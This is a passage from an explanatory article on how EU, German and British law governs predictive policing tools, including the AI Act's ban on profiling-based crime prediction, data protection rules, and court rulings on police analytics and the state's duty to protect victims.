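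The ban expressly exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, if police suspect two men of planning an armed robbery because they have discussed buying guns in an online chat group, officers may use AI to combine a place forecast with camera records of the men's cars. They could not start with a computer's list of likely robbers and then look for a reason to suspect the people on it.

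Software that relies on criminal records is harder to classify. Scoring someone on their convictions is profiling, since it uses personal data to predict behaviour. On a strict reading, a score based only on such records would break the ban. But the Commission accepts tools that help decide whether to release a prisoner early or keep a defendant in custody before trial, reasoning that verifiable facts already connect these people to a crime.

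The draft guidelines on high-risk systems say that point 6(d) excludes tools based solely on past criminal behaviour, but their examples of tools it covers include one that predicts reoffending from a prisoner's earlier record. A final version would need to resolve this inconsistency, because many offender scores use little other information.

The Chicago list scored people after a single arrest, even if prosecutors had dropped the charge. An arrest is a verifiable fact, but it concerns an old accusation and is weak evidence that the person is now planning a shooting. A European court could reasonably find such a score illegal for most people on the list but allow a similar one for people on parole. The usual defence of offender lists would then have legal force only for people already under supervision.

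### When a map becomes a profile

A place forecast falls outside the ban and the high-risk list as long as it doesn't assess individuals. The Commission's draft gives the example of software that rates the threat of terrorism in a district of government buildings. The system isn't high-risk because the rating applies to everyone in the district.

The legal position changes if a place forecast contributes to a person's risk score. Suppose software marks a street as high risk for burglary. Police who patrol the street in response are using a place forecast. If a second program raises each resident's risk score for living there, the combined system profiles people, and it could break the ban if it has no other evidence against them. A vendor can't avoid this by selling the map and the score as separate products, because the draft guidelines treat connected components as one system if their combined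 purpose is high-risk.

The law is less clear about the reverse case, where information about people is used to make the map. The original Dutch Crime Anticipation System used the homes of known suspects but gave nobody a score. The clearest exemption in the draft is for software that relies only on "geographical and non-personal data", and a suspect's address is personal data. Such a map would probably still be exempt under the Commission's general approach, which looks at whether a system evaluates individuals.

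### What changes, and when

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved them to 2 December 2027. This was partly because companies were still waiting for the technical standards they need. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published.

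In general, systems already in use when the high-risk duties take effect have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A suspect-ranking tool that police start using in November 2027 could run for almost three years without meeting the duties, while the same tool introduced a month later would have to meet them at once. The ban has no such grace period.

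Once the duties apply, suppliers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Police must assess the system's effect on people's rights before using it, and assign oversight to staff with the training and authority to reject a result. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation, although other laws may limit this right during an investigation. These duties could have exposed some of the faults in Chicago's programme, such as its out-of-date scores.

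The guidelines on high-risk systems still appear to be in draft in late 2026. The consultation was open until 23 June, and Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, notes that even the final version won't be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Since August 2025, breaking the ban has been punishable by fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined. No fine for illegal crime prediction appears to have become public so far.

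The Dutch justice ministry recently acted against an offender tool without relying on the AI Act. The probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that its estimates were wrong in a quarter of cases and that it used outdated data, breached privacy law and created a risk of discrimination. The ministry told the service to fix the algorithm or stop using it.

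### Should the ban cover places?

Campaigners object most strongly to the exemption for maps. In *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems*, published after the political deal on the Act, the criminal justice group Fair Trials complains that police across Europe widely use geographic systems and that these reinforce racism and discrimination. It also criticises the rule that lets police leave their high-risk systems out of the public part of an EU database.

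The final ban is weaker than the version the European Parliament voted for in June 2023. That version did not contain the word "solely", and it listed a person's location and past criminal behaviour among the grounds that could make a prediction illegal. But it still concerned profiling, so it might not have covered a simple map of past burglaries either.

Ferris and Lyall want to prohibit both kinds of system, and Amnesty International's British section has also called for a ban on both. Ferris and Lyall argue that in the four countries they studied, police hot spots fall disproportionately on neighbourhoods where poor and minority people live and work, and that people there may face identity checks, searches and raids. The simulations of Oakland and the audit of PredPol's forecasts support part of their argument, since they show that a map can concentrate police on minority neighbourhoods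 without profiling anyone.

There is still a good case for a narrower ban. Forecasting where crime will happen doesn't involve treating anyone as a suspect, and well-aimed patrols can protect the people who suffer most from crime. A ban on forecasting software would also leave police free to use ordinary crime maps, as Oakland's ban does. A ban on every risk assessment of individuals would cover tools that help to decide which women need protection from violent partners.

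These arguments justify leaving maps out of the ban, but not out of the high-risk list. If suppliers had to test their forecasts for bias and keep records of them, researchers could more easily find out whether the forecasts were sending police to the wrong places. RAND said only that labelling areas "appears to pose fewer problems", whereas the AI Act treats those problems as too small to need special duties.

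### Data protection rules for the police

European law still applies to place forecasts that use personal data. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which member states had to put into national law by May 2018, covers police use of personal data with or without AI. A map built from suspects' addresses uses personal data even if the finished map contains no names. Police need a legal basis for using those addresses and may use only as many as the purpose requires.

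The directive also requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted people, victims and others such as witnesses. A force that gave people a single score for their risk of either shooting someone or being shot, as Chicago did, would have trouble explaining which of these groups the score put them in.

The directive restricts decisions that seriously affect someone and rely solely on automated processing. A national law must authorise them, and the person must at least be able to have a human intervene. Police may not use profiling that discriminates on grounds such as ethnicity, religion or health.

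In *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case about air passengers, the Court of Justice ruled that a person must check each automated match individually, using objective criteria, before police act on it. EU countries produce these matches by comparing passengers' booking details with databases and with set criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The court noted that at least five out of six automated matches in 2018 and 2019 had turned out to be wrong when officials checked them. It also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the matching criteria without human involvement.

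A nominal check may not be enough. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to refuse a loan. The case concerned the EU's general data protection law, and how far its reasoning extends to police is uncertain. But the ruling may be a problem for any force whose officers almost always accept the computer's result, as Spanish officers do with VioGén.

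### The German ruling on police data

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed police to search several databases together. Police in Hesse were doing this with a platform built on Palantir's software. A civil liberties group, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (Society for Civil Rights), organised the constitutional complaint against both laws.

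The states argued that police already held the data lawfully. The court replied that combining the data is a new intrusion, because it can reveal things that no single file contains. For example, one database might record that a woman witnessed a fight, another that she reported a stolen bicycle, and a third that she once shared a flat with a drug dealer. None of these facts makes her a suspect, but a platform that combines them might make her look like a dealer's associate who is repeatedly linked to crimes.

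The court did not ban such platforms, but it held that the grounds police need to use them depend on how deeply the analysis intrudes into people's lives. The depth of the intrusion depends on the kind and amount of data and on what the software does with it. If a law lets police search almost any data by almost any method, they may do so only when there are specific signs of a danger to especially important interests, such as someone's life or freedom. If the law limits the data and methods, police can use the platform on weaker grounds.

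Both laws failed this test. They let police analyse data to prevent serious crimes before there was any identifiable danger, with few limits on the data or the methods. The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately. It let Hesse keep using its provision under restrictions until the end of September 2023 at the latest, to give the state time to replace it.

This approach treats the aims differently without sorting them into fixed categories. The court considered that software that assesses how dangerous particular people are could be an especially serious intrusion. By the same logic, a forecast that reveals nothing about individuals needs less justification. In the earlier example of the burglar's grey van, police would have a much better basis for their search after the three burglaries than before the first.

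The ruling changed the laws more than it reduced use of the technology. Hesse passed a new provision in summer 2023 and kept its platform. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia also use Palantir's software, and Baden-Württemberg gave its police a legal basis for such analysis in November 2025. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte has brought further complaints, including one against Bavaria's law, so the court will probably have to define more precisely how much analysis it allows.

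### When police miss a warning

European law gives victims more protection than the US Constitution does. The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from the EU, binds every EU country and Britain. Under *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a state can violate the right to life if its authorities knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

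The European Court of Human Rights applied this to domestic violence in *Kurt v. Austria* (2021). A woman had told police that her husband beat her and threatened to kill their children. Police barred him from the home but not from the children's school, where he shot their eight-year-old son three days later. The court held that authorities must make their own thorough assessment of the danger and not rely only on what the victim tells them. They must also consider the risk to each child separately. But the court found, by ten votes to seven, that Austria had not violated the boy's right to life, because the officers could not have told from what they knew that there was a real and immediate risk of a killing at the school.

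A low score is therefore no defence if officers ignored an obvious threat, but a wrong score doesn't prove that they broke the law. The family of a woman like Lobna Hemid would have to show what the police knew or should have found out.

British courts apply the same duty. In 2009 Joanna Michael rang the emergency number in Wales and said that her former partner was threatening to kill her. The call handler passed the call to the neighbouring force without mentioning the threat, and that force gave it a lower priority. Her former partner killed her before officers arrived. In 2015 the Supreme Court rejected the family's ordinary negligence claim but let their human rights claim go to trial.

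Police also have a duty to investigate serious violence. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld damages for two women attacked by John Worboys, a London taxi driver, because serious failures in the investigation had left him free to attack others. A force that missed an obvious suspect because its software ranked him low might face a similar claim. A neighbourhood that gets too few patrols rarely has such a remedy, because the duty to protect mostly concerns identifiable people at risk.

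### Which British laws apply

General laws on searches, data, equality and human rights govern how British police use predictions. In England and Wales, an officer usually needs reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is carrying something illegal, such as drugs or a knife, before searching them in the street. Under the official code for these searches, a previous conviction can't provide those grounds, either alone or combined with the person's appearance. An officer therefore couldn't search a man just because his record had given him a high risk score.

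A place forecast could have a greater effect than an offender list. Under section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, a senior officer who reasonably believes that serious violence may take place in an area can authorise searches there for up to 24 hours, with a possible extension. Officers may then search anyone in the area for weapons without suspecting them of anything. The senior officer can't simply defer to a computer, but nothing in the section prevents a forecast from being part of the reason. A forecast could therefore help remove the suspicion requirement for everyone in the area, which being on an offender list would not do even for the person listed.

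Britain kept most of the EU's police data rules in its Data Protection Act 2018, including the distinction between suspects and victims. London's Metropolitan Police had set up its Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots to rank suspected gang members by their risk of violence. In 2018 the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, found under the earlier law that the list did not clearly distinguish people who had committed gang crimes from victims of those crimes, and that officers had shared it too widely. The police accepted in 2022 that they had run the list unlawfully, removed more than 1,000 names, and scrapped it in 2024.

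The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since relaxed the rules on decisions made entirely by computer. Police can make more of these decisions without specific legal authority, though they must normally tell the person affected and let them challenge the decision. Most predictive tools only advise an officer, so the change matters less for these tools than the general requirements of fairness and accuracy.

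The most useful British precedent is a case about facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The judges found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist (the "who question") and where to put the cameras (the "where question"). They also found that the force had broken its equality duty, because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

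The equality duty applies to every public authority, whatever technology it uses. A police force that bought a crime map without considering its effect on minority neighbourhoods could face a legal challenge, even if the map named nobody. The "who" part of the ruling is harder to apply to maps because it concerned the private lives of people whose faces the cameras scanned.

### The proposed British ban

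In June 2025, the Green MP Siân Berry proposed adding a ban on predictive policing to the government's Crime and Policing Bill. Her clause would have stopped police from using AI, profiling or automated decision-making to assess how likely people or groups were to offend. It went further than the EU's ban, which covers only predictions based solely on profiling. The House of Commons passed the bill that month without the clause, and the ban did not become law.

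In late 2026 Britain still has no law specific to predictive policing, and the government wants police to use more AI. It hopes to have the crime map by 2030, and in January 2026 it announced plans to spend £115 million over three years on police AI, including a new national centre. Police chiefs have agreed on principles for using AI responsibly, but people can't sue over those alone. Someone who wants to challenge a prediction has to find out that it exists and then show that the police broke one of the general laws.
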